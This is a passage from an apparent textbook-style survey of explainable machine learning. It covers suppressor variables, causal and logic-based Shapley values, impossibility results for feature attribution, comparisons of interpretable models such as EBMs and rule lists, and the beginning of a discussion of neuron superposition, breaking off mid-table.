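Asthma was at least related to the outcome. A feature can improve a model's predictions without even that. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, consider a target y that is −1 or 1 equally often. One instrument records y plus some noise e, and another records only the noise:

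x₁ = y + e and x₂ = e

The best model subtracts one from the other:

f = x₁ − x₂ = y + e − e = y

Here x₂ has a weight of −1, equal in size to the weight of x₁, although x₂ is independent of y. Such a feature is called a suppressor. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the sign of x₁ alone gives the right class 84% of the time. Using x₂ alone is no better than guessing, but using both features gives the right class every time.

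This model is very easy to read, but it would be a mistake to take the −1 to mean that y tends to be low when x₂ is high. Other scores lead to the same mistake. When x₁ is 1.5 and x₂ is 0.5, both Integrated Gradients and marginal Shapley values, relative to a baseline of zero, give x₁ an attribution of 1.5 and x₂ an attribution of −0.5. Permutation importance, measured with squared error, is 4 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. Retraining a linear model without x₂ raises its error from 0 to 0.5. All these numbers are correct, because the model does rely on x₂ for its accuracy.

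The two kinds of intervention also affect the output differently here, though neither affects y. If we type in a value of x₂ that is higher by 1, the output falls by 1. If the noise itself rises by 1, both instruments record the increase and the output stays the same. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) note this difference in *Explainable AI needs formalization* and question what it means to say that such a model "uses" x₂.

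They give a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model adjusts for age, which becomes a suppressor. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine patients who eat breakfast before a blood test for diabetes:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

Diabetes is 1 for the 15% of patients who have it and 0 for the rest, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Suppose two patients both have a reading of 140, but one ate 60 grams of carbohydrates at breakfast and the other ate 100. The first has about a 93% probability of diabetes and the second about 2%, because the larger breakfast accounts for most of the second patient's reading. A correct model will therefore lower its estimate as carbohydrates rise for the same reading, and a plot of its Shapley values could make a big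 breakfast look protective against diabetes.

### Should an important feature have to predict the target?

The 2021 paper *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* argued that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical relationship with the target. Haufe and colleagues make this a requirement for attribution methods, so a method may give nonzero scores only to features associated with the target. LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, LRP and permutation importance all fail this requirement, as we would expect from the example with two instruments.

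Their argument is based on how people use the scores. A doctor may reject a good model because it gives weight to a feature unrelated to the disease, while a scientist may spend years studying such a feature. An auditor may also misjudge a hiring model. Suppose that members of one group score 5 points lower on a test than equally able people from another. The best model adds 5 points to their scores, so group membership gets a sizeable attribution even though the adjustment makes the output independent of the group.

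In the two-instrument example, one method that meets the requirement scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, which measures how much the two vary together. The output is y, so x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0.

The opposing view is that an explanation of a model should credit every feature the model uses. This follows from Janzing and colleagues' position that a feature should score zero only if changing it doesn't change the output. An engineer would agree, because if the second instrument jams at zero, the model's accuracy drops from 100% to 84%, and a score of zero for x₂ would have given no warning of this. In the hiring example, two people with identical test results get different scores because of their group, and someone could reasonably object to that even if the adjustment is accurate.

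The requirement also rules out features that matter only in combination. Suppose that y is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads. Knowing one coin doesn't help predict y, but knowing both determines it, so a method that met the requirement would have to give both coins zero. Martin and Haufe accept that scoring features one at a time is not enough. Requiring association also doesn't prevent the mistakes described earlier, since asthma was associated with survival, and the watermark that Clark and colleagues put on most of their dog pictures was associated with dogs. Haufe and colleagues call their requirement necessary but not sufficient, yet the coin example shows that it isn't always necessary.

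This requirement is sensible for anyone who wants to claim that a feature is informative about the target on its own, but it is too strict as a test of whether an explanation describes a model correctly. Haufe and colleagues themselves say that a regulator, a physician and a developer need different explanations. An analyst can easily report each feature's own association with the target next to its attribution. A feature with a large attribution and no association is probably either a suppressor or part of an interaction.

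### What causal Shapley values require and provide

Marginal Shapley values ignore correlations between features, and conditional ones respect them without regard to what causes what. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, propose a third definition:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

The formula looks like the one Janzing and colleagues use, but here the intervention takes place in the world, so setting one feature can change others. To calculate v, we need a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each feature to those it directly affects.

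Suppose a model predicts bicycle rentals from temperature alone, adding 100 rentals per degree, and ignores the season. Winter days are on average 10 degrees colder than the yearly average. Today is a winter day only 6 degrees below that average, so the model predicts 600 fewer rentals than usual. The causal graph has an arrow from season to temperature.

| Features set | Marginal v | Causal v |
|---|---|---|
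| None | 0 | 0 |
| Season | 0 | −1,000 |
| Temperature | −600 | −600 |
| Both | −600 | −600 |
| **Shapley value of season** | **0** | **−500** |
| **Shapley value of temperature** | **−600** | **−100** |

Causal Shapley values credit the season for making the day cold. They can also be divided into direct and indirect effects, and here the season's entire −500 is indirect. A variant that always sets causes before their effects gives −1,000 for the season and +400 for the temperature. The temperature's value is positive because the day is mild for winter.

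Conditional Shapley values would also be −500 and −100 here. They differ from the causal ones if the model uses the season but not the temperature, as a model of hotel bookings might. Conditional values then give the temperature part of the credit because it is correlated with the season, while causal values give it none because warming the air does not change the season. Heskes and colleagues show that quite different graphs can fit the same feature data, so the graph has to come at least partly from knowledge of the subject. They offer a version of the method for people who know only part of the graph. *Causal SHAP* (2025) estimates the graph from the data with a causal discovery algorithm, so its attributions depend on how accurate that estimate is.

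Even with the right graph, these values describe how changes in the world would move the model's prediction, not the outcome. The pneumonia model would still have shown a negative direct effect for asthma. A value of zero is also ambiguous. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, note that positive and negative effects can cancel out, though they know of no evidence on how often this happens.

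Martin and Haufe's own method, cc-Shapley, measures how much observing one feature changes the expected target, rather than the prediction, when we set the other features by intervention. If we set the glucose level ourselves, we can no longer learn anything about diabetes from the carbohydrates in someone's breakfast, so carbohydrates score zero. Features that work in combination, like the two coins, keep their scores. The method needs a causal graph too, and it assumes that the features and the target have no hidden common causes. It doesn't identify causes either, because glucose still scores highly even though lowering someone's glucose would not cure the diabetes in this example.

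### When importance can guide a hypothesis

Scientists without a causal graph can still learn from importance scores, provided they know which association each score measures. Ewald and Bothmann give the example of a doctor studying biological markers of a disease. The doctor may ask which markers are related to the disease at all, or which add information beyond all the others and are therefore worth measuring. The doctor needs a different score for each question. The table lists some of the conditions under which a nonzero score supports a conclusion.

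| Score other than zero | What follows | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | The feature alone is associated with the target | Among cases with the same target value, the feature is independent of the others |
| Gain in accuracy from a model with only this feature, compared with a constant prediction | The feature alone is associated with the target | Both models predict as well as possible |
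| Conditional permutation importance | The feature adds information to the others | The shuffled values keep the feature's true relationship with the others |
| Loss of accuracy after removing the feature and retraining | The feature adds information to the others | Both models predict as well as possible |

The suppressor does not meet the first condition, because x₁ and x₂ rise and fall together among cases with the same y. Ewald and Bothmann found a similar problem in a simulation with 10,000 cases. Two features were almost identical and unrelated to the target, but the fitted linear model contained the terms 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂. These terms nearly cancelled out until shuffling broke the link between the two features' values, so permutation importance marked both as relevant. A model with only one of these features would have shown that it was useless.

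Concluding from a score of zero that there is no association requires stronger assumptions, because the model may have missed one. For the last three rows, Ewald and Bothmann require the best possible model under cross-entropy, a measure of error for predicted probabilities. In practice, nobody can be certain of having such a model. They also advise adjusting for the number of features tested.

Establishing an association in this way gives a scientist a reason to investigate the feature further, but does not show whether it is a cause. The last two rows can even give zero for a real cause. If the season affects bicycle rentals only through temperature, knowing the season adds nothing to the prediction once we know the temperature. A feature with no conditional importance may therefore still be worth investigating as a cause.

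Raskutti and colleagues prove that if experimenters assign a feature's values at random, the feature is associated with the outcome exactly when it affects the outcome. In the pneumonia case, this would have meant randomly sending some asthma patients home, which Caruana and colleagues consider unethical. Biologists can run such experiments on cells by suppressing one gene at a time and measuring how the others respond. But a model trained on the results may predict well only because it has learned how cells react to any interference, so its accuracy doesn't show that it has learned what a particular gene does. Even when suppressing one gene changes another, the effect may pass through a third, and Raskutti and colleagues argue that direct effects are more relevant for choosing drug targets.

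## What an attribution says about how the model will behave

People often treat an attribution as a forecast. If income has a score of zero, an applicant may conclude that earning more would not change the model's output, and if the score is positive, that earning more would raise it. Neither conclusion follows, even when the software has calculated the score exactly. Suppose the model is

f = x₁ + 2x₁x₂

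where the features are independent and both have a mean of 0. For the input (1, −1) the output is −1, and the marginal averages behind the Shapley values are:

| Present features | v |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 |
| x₁ and x₂ | −1 |

x₁ adds 1 if it is added first and −1 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 0. But when x₂ is −1, the formula reduces to −x₁, so raising x₁ by 0.1 lowers the output by 0.1. The sign can also be misleading, as with the V-shaped effect described earlier. At (1, −0.8), x₁ has a Shapley value of +0.2, yet raising x₁ lowers the output.

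Published research relies on this kind of inference. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trials' measure of survival. But a criterion with large effects that cancelled out would also have a value near zero.

### The impossibility theorem

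Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the problem is not confined to odd examples. They imagine a user who wants to distinguish two ways a model might behave when one feature moves a little, by up to δ in either direction. The output might rise or fall with the feature, for instance, or it might change or stay the same. The user sees only the attribution and may apply any rule to it. For the choice between rising and falling, let the specificity be the probability that the rule gives the right answer for a rising model, and the sensitivity the same probability for a falling one. Both refer to the model in the class for which the rule does worst. For every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, the theorem says that

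specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Flipping a coin gives 0.5 and 0.5, and always answering "rising" gives 1 and 0. No rule based on the attribution can guarantee a better combination than these.

The theorem assumes that the baseline extends beyond the small range the user is asking about. A single training case outside that range is enough, as is a black image. The theorem also assumes that the class of models is rich enough to include models that behave in either of the two ways near the input and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks with ReLUs meet this condition at moderate sizes, but linear models don't.

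Three models with a single feature show how the proof works. The input is x = 2 and the baseline is x = 0.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Around x = 2 | Attribution of x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x/2 | 0 | 1 | rises | 1 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 0 | 1 | stays flat | 1 |
| 2x up to x = 1, then 3 − x | 0 | 1 | falls | 1 |

Because there is only one feature, every method that satisfies completeness must give it an attribution of f(2) − f(0) = 1. The general proof works in reverse, starting with any behaviour near the input and then changing the model farther away until its average output over the baseline produces any chosen attribution. Every attribution is therefore compatible with every behaviour near the input.

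This worst-case result doesn't show that attributions for a network trained on real data will mislead people half the time, because training may rarely produce the models that cause the problem. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove an average result for a much simpler class. For models of the form ax² − x, where a comes from a standard normal distribution, the output at x = 1 rises with x if a is above 0.5. The attribution at that point, relative to a baseline with a mean of 0 and an average square of 0.6, is positive only if a is above 2.5. Its sign is therefore wrong for about 30% of these models.

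### Experiments on eight data sets

Bilodeau and colleagues tested trained networks on five tables of data (on wines, credit applications, chess positions, bacterial proteins and the ages of abalone) and three standard sets of images. For each data set, they trained ten networks and drew 20 test examples. The classifiers were between 80% and 100% accurate on average.

They measured a feature's actual effect by making 20 copies of an example, moving the feature in even steps up to 10% of its full range in each direction, and running the network on every copy. This showed whether the output was higher on average when the feature was above its original value or below it, and whether the output varied more than it did for 80% of a comparison sample. They then tried to answer the same questions from the attributions. An attribution above some threshold counted as a prediction that the output would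 rise, and a large absolute attribution counted as a prediction that the output was sensitive to the feature. They tried 40 thresholds so that the results wouldn't depend on one arbitrary cut-off.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every test. On tabular data, LIME, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over slightly noisy copies of the input) sometimes did much better, but failed in many cases. On images, all the methods were close to guessing. Changing the range from 10% to anything between 1% and 50% made little difference.

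Part of the failure comes from the rule for predicting direction. In the linear model 2a − 3b, where both features average 1, someone with a = 0 has an attribution of −2 for a, although raising a would raise the score. The sign depends on both the direction of the feature's effect and whether the person's value is above or below the baseline. A user who knew this would divide the attribution by the person's value minus the baseline, which for a linear model gives the exact weight. This probably helps explain why Integrated Gradients did worse with a baseline of average values than with every feature at its minimum, since nobody is below the minimum.

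Bilodeau and colleagues adopted the rule because people use attributions this way, and the experiments are good evidence against the practice. The experiments are weaker evidence about how much a careful reader could learn from attributions, although the theorem covers every rule, including division. The image results also concern single pixels, and few people expect to learn much from changing one pixel.

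### Models simple enough for attributions to be informative

Dividing an attribution by the feature's distance from the baseline gives the slope of a linear model because that slope is the same everywhere. For smooth nonlinear models, Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove an upper bound on how far an attribution can be from the gradient times that distance. The bound grows with the number of features and the model's maximum curvature.

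The plain gradient is an exception to the theorem because it is not complete and uses no baseline. For a small enough change in a feature, it correctly shows whether the output is sensitive to that change. Shrinking the change doesn't help with SHAP or Integrated Gradients, because their scores still depend on what the model does at the distant baseline. But we can't tell from the gradient alone how small the change must be, because the output may reverse direction just beyond the point where we measured the slope.

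Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, make this condition precise. They start with all the models of some class that give the prediction we have seen, and ask whether the explanation narrows down what those models could predict for a random sample of other inputs. If it does, they call the explanation informative. Ruling out a few models is not enough if the remaining ones can still produce every possible pattern of predictions. Their main results come in pairs:

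| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions | Functions with limited slope and curvature |
| Marginal SHAP values | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees of small depth |
| Nearest input with a different classification | All differentiable functions | Functions with limited slope |

The negative results hold for any finite number of explanations of the same model, so collecting more of them doesn't remove the problem. Günther and colleagues conjecture that explanations of single predictions can be useful for every input only if the model is already simple. They suggest supplying further information with an explanation, such as a guarantee of how quickly the output can change. A user who has an attribution and knows that the model is a shallow decision tree can draw conclusions that the attribution alone doesn't support.

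### A high score for a feature that cannot change the prediction

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) make a different criticism, based on logic, in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*. They look for sufficient sets of features, which guarantee a prediction when held at their present values, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set from which no feature can be removed without losing the guarantee.

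One of their examples is a function of four features, each 0 or 1. We can think of it as an alarm with three detectors, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and a main switch, x₄. The alarm sounds if the switch is on and exactly one detector reads 0. At the moment all four features are 1 and the alarm is silent. The three detector readings guarantee silence whether the switch is on or off, and they are the only minimal set of features that does. The detectors are therefore relevant and the switch is irrelevant.

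In the Shapley calculation, the absent features take the values 0 and 1 equally often. The next table shows how much the switch adds to the average output for each number of detectors already present.

| Detectors present | Average output without x₄ | Average output with x₄ | x₄ adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row has the same weight, so the switch gets a score of 11/64, or about 0.17, while each detector gets about −0.12. The switch is irrelevant, but its score is the largest of the four in absolute value.

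Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four such features and found that in 61.7% of them, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one for at least one input. Across all inputs to all the functions, this happens about 10% of the time, and an irrelevant feature ranks first less than 0.2% of the time. These percentages are not estimates for models in use, because they weight all functions equally and training favours some over others.

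One reply is that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. Relevance concerns what could change this prediction when we know the other features, while the Shapley value averages over situations in which we know only some of them. When the feature is on, the alarm is more likely to sound in most of those situations, and 0.17 is the correct average. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI (2023)* records the objection that these may be "different and unrelated measures" and responds that it would be mystifying if Shapley values had a meaning that did not mislead people. It cites an influential 2010 claim that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero.

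That claim is too loose. The dummy-player axiom gives zero to a feature that adds nothing to any set, and the switch adds something to seven of the eight sets it can join. So the example refutes a common reading of Shapley values, but not Shapley values as averages. Relevance is also limited, because it gives only a yes or no. And since a guarantee must cover every combination of values, including ones that never occur, few features may count as irrelevant in a model that has many.

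### A corrected definition

In 2024 the critics proposed keeping Shapley's formula but changing the quantity it divides among the features. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes the new definition, which gives a set of features the value 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 if it does not. In the alarm example, only sets that contain all three detectors have the value 1, so each detector scores ⅓ and the switch scores 0.

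They also give an example in which the usual values fail more plainly. A model has two features, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 whenever x₁ is 1. If x₁ is 0, it returns −½ when x₂ is 0 and 1½ when x₂ is 1. For the input (1, 1), x₁ alone guarantees the output, yet the usual Shapley values are 0 for x₁ and ¼ for x₂. Under the new definition, x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. For models with numerical outputs, the user chooses how large a change must be to count as a different prediction.

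No one has yet found a fast exact algorithm for the new scores. *The Explanation Game (2025)* introduces a program called nuSHAP that estimates them by sampling. For some kinds of model, the program can use logic to check the guarantees. For complex models, it checks only whether the prediction holds across a sample of inputs, so the guarantee covers only that sample.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings of nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 data sets, using an overlap measure that runs from 0 to 1 and weights the top three features most. Average overlap ranged from 0.84 for decision trees on a small data set of irises to 0.00 for a neural network on handwritten digits. They describe these results as essentially no correlation, but the two methods mostly agreed for the trees. The low overlap elsewhere shows that the choice of question affects the ranking, but it doesn't show which ranking is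 better.

The new scores also leave out information that the old ones contain. They can't be negative, and they add up to 1 instead of to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. Someone who wants to know which features keep a prediction from changing may prefer them, but they don't show whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output.

### When methods disagree about the same prediction

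Most users run into these differences when two programs give them different explanations. In an influential early study, Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four data sets. Sarpong and Commey report that the median rank correlation was below 0.5 between methods that many people treat as interchangeable.

Newer measurements give similar results. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives (2026)* compared SHAP and LIME on a credit-risk ensemble, ranking features from 100 explained cases. The two top-ten lists shared eight features, but the rank correlation was only 0.43, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero with so few features. LIME's most important feature, whether the borrower owned a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP. A lender could safely use either list to see roughly which features mattered, but not to identify the most important one. *XALIGN (2026)* found that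 TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME sometimes disagreed even about whether a range of feature values pushed the prediction up or down.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. For example, for f = x₁ + 2x₁x₂ at (1, −1), the gradient is −1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, while the Shapley values are 0 and −1. The signs for x₂ differ because raising x₂ would raise the output, but its present value, which is below average, lowers the output compared with the baseline. Sarpong and Commey therefore recommend checking that both methods explain the same output, divide the input into the same features and fill in absent features in the same way. A remaining difference can point to a problem with one of the methods only if all three match.

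Agreement between attribution methods is also weaker evidence than it seems. *XALIGN* treats it as a practical sign that an explanation is robust, but TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both estimate Shapley values, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. SHAP and Integrated Gradients agreed perfectly on the three one-feature models above, yet their attributions did not distinguish a rising output from a falling one. Agreement between models can be misleading too. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set (2026)* explained 27 models that predicted wine quality about equally well. LIME ranked the same feature first for practically every model and input, while under SHAP the models disagreed in roughly a tenth of comparisons. The apparent consensus under LIME may therefore be partly due to the method.

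A model's owner can also make attributions look harmless, as several studies cited by Günther and colleagues have shown.

### Asking the model directly

If the question is how the output would respond to a change, we can make the change and run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then testing it by repeated queries. In practice this takes five steps:

1. **State the task.** Name the output, the features that may change, how far they may move and how large a change in the output would matter. An applicant might ask whether a rise in income of up to $5,000 would bring the predicted risk of default below 10%.
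2. **Decide what happens to the other features.** Keeping them fixed tests the model's response to one input. To test a real pay rise that would also reduce the applicant's bonus, change both inputs.
3. **Create the changed inputs.** For one feature, use values spread evenly over the range. For several features, draw random combinations.
4. **Run the model** on each input and compare the outputs with the original one.
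5. **Report the range and the number of queries** along with the answer, since the model may behave differently outside that range.

With one feature, this means drawing part of an individual conditional expectation curve, which takes few runs of the model. Bilodeau and colleagues needed only 20 runs per feature to find the correct answer in their experiments. The SHAP values they tested on tabular data combined 100 background cases with 500 sets of features, which can take 50,000 runs to explain one example. For a tree ensemble, the answer can be exact. The output can change only when the feature crosses one of the thresholds in the trees, so one query in each interval between thresholds covers every possible value of the feature.

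For other models, a guarantee requires a limit on how steep the model can be. Let L be the greatest possible slope, δ the length of the range we test, and ε the smallest change in output that matters. If the output moves by ε somewhere inside the range, it must differ from its original value over a stretch at least 2ε/L long. A random query lands in that stretch with a probability of at least 2ε/(Lδ). After n queries, the chance of having noticed the change is at least

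1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

There are no false alarms, because a model that ignores the feature never changes its output. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, each query has a 40% chance of finding the change, and five queries find it 92% of the time.

The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, with the same settings, testing ten features, such as ten pixels that may hold a watermark, takes about 20,000 runs for a success rate above 90%. Each further feature multiplies this by 2.5, so twenty features would need about 200 million runs. They show that no method can do much better in the worst case, although methods that exploit a model's structure may need far fewer runs.

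People rarely know a limit on how steeply a large neural network's output can change, and without one, unchanged outputs at the tested values don't rule out a jump between them. Some of the changed inputs may also be impossible in reality, as with shuffled features. A rejected applicant usually can't run the lender's model, and the lender may limit an auditor's queries.

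## Models that can be read directly, and reading the inside of neural networks

Changing a model's inputs shows how its output responds, but not how the model calculates that output. Some researchers restrict the model so that training produces a calculation short or simple enough to read. Others let a neural network train freely and then try to work out what it has learned to do, a field known as mechanistic interpretability.

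### Rule lists and small trees

One of Rudin's examples of a readable model predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years. This is the whole model:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three previous offences, predict an arrest.
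- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County, Florida, this list had similar rates of true and false alarms to the courts' proprietary model COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Readers can easily see how age and previous offences interact in the list, since two previous offences count against a 22-year-old but not a 30-year-old. The list also leaves less room for data entry errors. If clerks get 1% of answers wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one error.

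A program called CORELS found the list by minimizing

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, a further rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point, or ten cases in a thousand. The usual algorithms for growing trees choose one split at a time and don't go back to improve earlier choices, so they may use 200 conditions where five would do. CORELS finds the best list by this measure. It rules out large groups of lists without trying them, and it took less than a minute on the Broward data. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (Rudin and Carlson, 2019) gives the same kind of objective for trees, with a penalty on the number of leaves.

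Scoring systems can also be read directly, and doctors have long made them by hand. A program called RiskSLIM chooses a few features and gives each a whole number of points. In Rudin's example, which predicts arrest within three years of release, being 18 to 24 adds a point, being 40 or over subtracts one, and various kinds of arrest record add more. A 20-year-old with no earlier arrests scores 1, a predicted risk of 50%, while a 45-year-old with none scores −1, a predicted risk of 11.9%.

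### Additive models and the Explainable Boosting Machine

Rules and points turn gradual effects into steps. A generalized additive model (GAM) gives each feature a curve of any shape and adds up the heights:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_N(x_N)

Here β₀ is a constant and g is a fixed conversion, such as from a probability to log-odds. If all the curves are straight lines, this is a linear model. A GAM computes its predictions directly from its curves, while partial dependence curves, which look similar, only summarize a model that has already been trained.

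The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) builds its curves from small trees and can add a surface f_jk(x_j, x_k) for selected pairs of features. The readable pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues was of this type. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, describe the software, which trains a model roughly as follows:

1. Start with a flat curve for every feature.
2. Fit a small tree to the model's current errors using only the first feature, and add a small fraction of the tree's predictions to that feature's curve.
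3. Do the same with the next feature and the errors that now remain. After the last feature, return to the first, and continue for up to several thousand rounds.
4. Repeat the training on resampled data and average the resulting curves.
5. Find the pairs of features that would remove most of the remaining error, and train a surface for each in the same way.

Because each step is so small, the order of the features hardly matters. An EBM contains only the interactions chosen in the last stage, while ordinary boosted trees can contain unlisted ones.

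To make a prediction, the software looks up one number per term and adds them. Here is an invented example for the risk that a borrower will default:

| Term | This applicant | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | | −1.0 |
| Income | $40,000 | +0.3 |
| Late payments in the past year | 2 | +0.9 |
| Age of oldest account | 12 years | −0.5 |
| Income and late payments together | $40,000 and 2 | +0.1 |
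| **Total (log-odds)** | | **−0.2** |

Log-odds of −0.2 correspond to a probability of 45%. To find what the model would predict without the late payments, we read the same curve at zero. If the curve is −0.6 there and the joint term is 0, the total is −1.8, or a probability of 14%. This answer is exact, but a Shapley value for late payments would not be enough to calculate it. In a model with no joint terms and with curves that average zero, the height of each curve is also the feature's marginal Shapley value on the log-odds scale, so we need no separate explanation method.

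### Whether readable models predict less well

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. She argues that on structured data with meaningful features, simple models often do about as well as boosted trees or neural networks once the data is properly prepared. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin co-wrote, says that readable models generally lose no accuracy even on fixed data sets.

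Rudin's theoretical argument is that if very many different models predict about equally well (the Rashomon set), one of them is probably simple. A practical argument comes from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On the same data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Understanding the results helped the team find mistakes in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

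Early tests of EBMs supported this view. Nori and colleagues compared methods at their default settings on five data sets, and the EBM's AUROC was always within 0.006 of the best. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a much larger comparison, is less favourable to EBMs. It examined 1,053 data sets, kept 51 that represented realistic tasks, and tested 16 kinds of model on them. It converted the results to Elo ratings, as in chess, where a lead of 400 points means ten expected wins for every loss. A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000. In the table, "tuned" means that the researchers tried up to 200 further settings and combined the most useful versions of the model.

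| Model | Elo, default | Elo, tuned | Average gap to the best method's error, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1246 | 1569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1206 | 1532 | 8.3% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1229 | 1446 | 9.1% |
| EBM | 1202 | 1292 | 14.4% |
| Random forest | 1000 | 1201 | 14.9% |
| Linear model | 856 | 919 | 30.6% |

With default settings, the EBM performed as well as LightGBM. After tuning, LightGBM would be expected to beat it on about 80% of data sets. The linear models performed poorly with or without tuning.

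These results are evidence against the idea that a readable model loses no accuracy on data used as supplied. They are a weaker test of Rudin's claim, because she expects readable models to make it easier to construct better features, and Erickson and colleagues did no feature engineering, which they acknowledge could change the ranking. A fair test would give two teams the same raw data and the same amount of time, and nobody seems to have run one at scale.

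The gap depends heavily on interactions between features. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, reports that adding pairwise interactions to an EBM cut its error on bicycle rental records from 99.8 to 49.4. The hour of the day probably matters differently on working days and weekends, and a model with a separate curve for each feature can't express that. On three classification tasks in the same study, adding pairs raised the AUROC by less than 0.01. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) finds that additive models lose accuracy where high-order interactions dominate but remain competitive on small tables.

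*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) covers small tables, with fewer than 2,000 cases and fewer than ten features. On the regression tasks, ranked by absolute error, EBMs had an average rank of 2.26 among six models, behind the neural network TabPFN, which came first at 1.63, and ahead of XGBoost at 3.30. Caruana, who helped to develop EBMs, is a co-author of the paper. Jia and colleagues ran the interaction-finding method SPEX on TabPFN and gave each EBM the four interactions that turned up most often. A post-hoc method can therefore help to build a readable model, whose accuracy can then be checked directly.

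TabPFN is a tabular foundation model, a network trained once on many artificial tables. For a new table, it takes the labelled rows as input and predicts the missing labels without further training. According to Neuralk-AI's *Seldon TFM family* (2026), such models now lead the TabArena rankings, ahead of tuned tree ensembles. The company's own Seldon, with about 213 million parameters, ranked fourth of 109 entries in November 2026. So the most accurate models for tables are now harder to read than the boosted trees Rudin argued against.

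### Choosing among readable models

In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared readable models with each other. They tested nine methods on 137 regression data sets and seven on 79 yes-or-no classification data sets, tuning each method separately for each data set. The study took more than 700,000 training runs. It included no tree ensembles or unrestricted neural networks, so it can't settle the dispute over whether readable models can match their accuracy.

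In regression, EBMs ranked first. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short equation that fits the data, was a close second, and a direct comparison found no significant difference between the two. Ordinary linear models ranked near the bottom. In classification, EBMs had a slight lead and naive Bayes did poorly. The other methods' results overlapped so much that neither the size of a data set nor its other measurable properties helped predict which method would perform best.

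The study also found that optimal sparse trees, which are built by searching for the smallest tree, had noticeably fewer nodes than ordinary trees and predicted almost as well. They took about a hundred times as long to train, but that may be acceptable for a model that a court will use for years.

### When a readable model is still hard to interpret

Correlated features also make an EBM's curves harder to interpret. Training tends to split an effect between identical copies of a feature, so each copy's curve looks flatter than their combined effect.

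Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, give an example in which no feature is an exact copy of another. Their target depended directly on x₁, x₅ and x₆, but x₅ was the square of x₃ plus a little noise. Additive models that used the three direct features had an average error of 0.528. When x₃ replaced x₅, the error was 0.539, a difference about as large as the variation between training runs. Both models are easy to read, but one shows a curve for x₃ and the other a curve for x₅. Zhang and colleagues suggest showing experts several good models instead of one.

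A readable model can also have too many parts to read. By default, the EBM software used by Koike adds five times as many pairs as there are features, so the 13 features of the bicycle data produce 13 curves and 65 surfaces. Many of these have irregular bumps that no one can check against what they know about the subject. Koike's alternative uses at most 15 terms, each a single smooth hill or valley over two features. Its error on the bicycle data was 66.0, between those of the EBMs with and without pairs.

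### Why one neuron can have several meanings

Nobody has written a chatbot as a list of rules or a sum of curves, so understanding language models means examining trained networks. Their owners can record the value of every unit, or neuron, for any input, but a single neuron rarely represents only one thing. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found a neuron in an image classifier that responded to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars.

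Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed how this can happen. A network can represent more internal features than it has neurons if few of them occur at the same time. Suppose that a layer has two neurons for three internal features. It can give each a different combination of values:

| Internal feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
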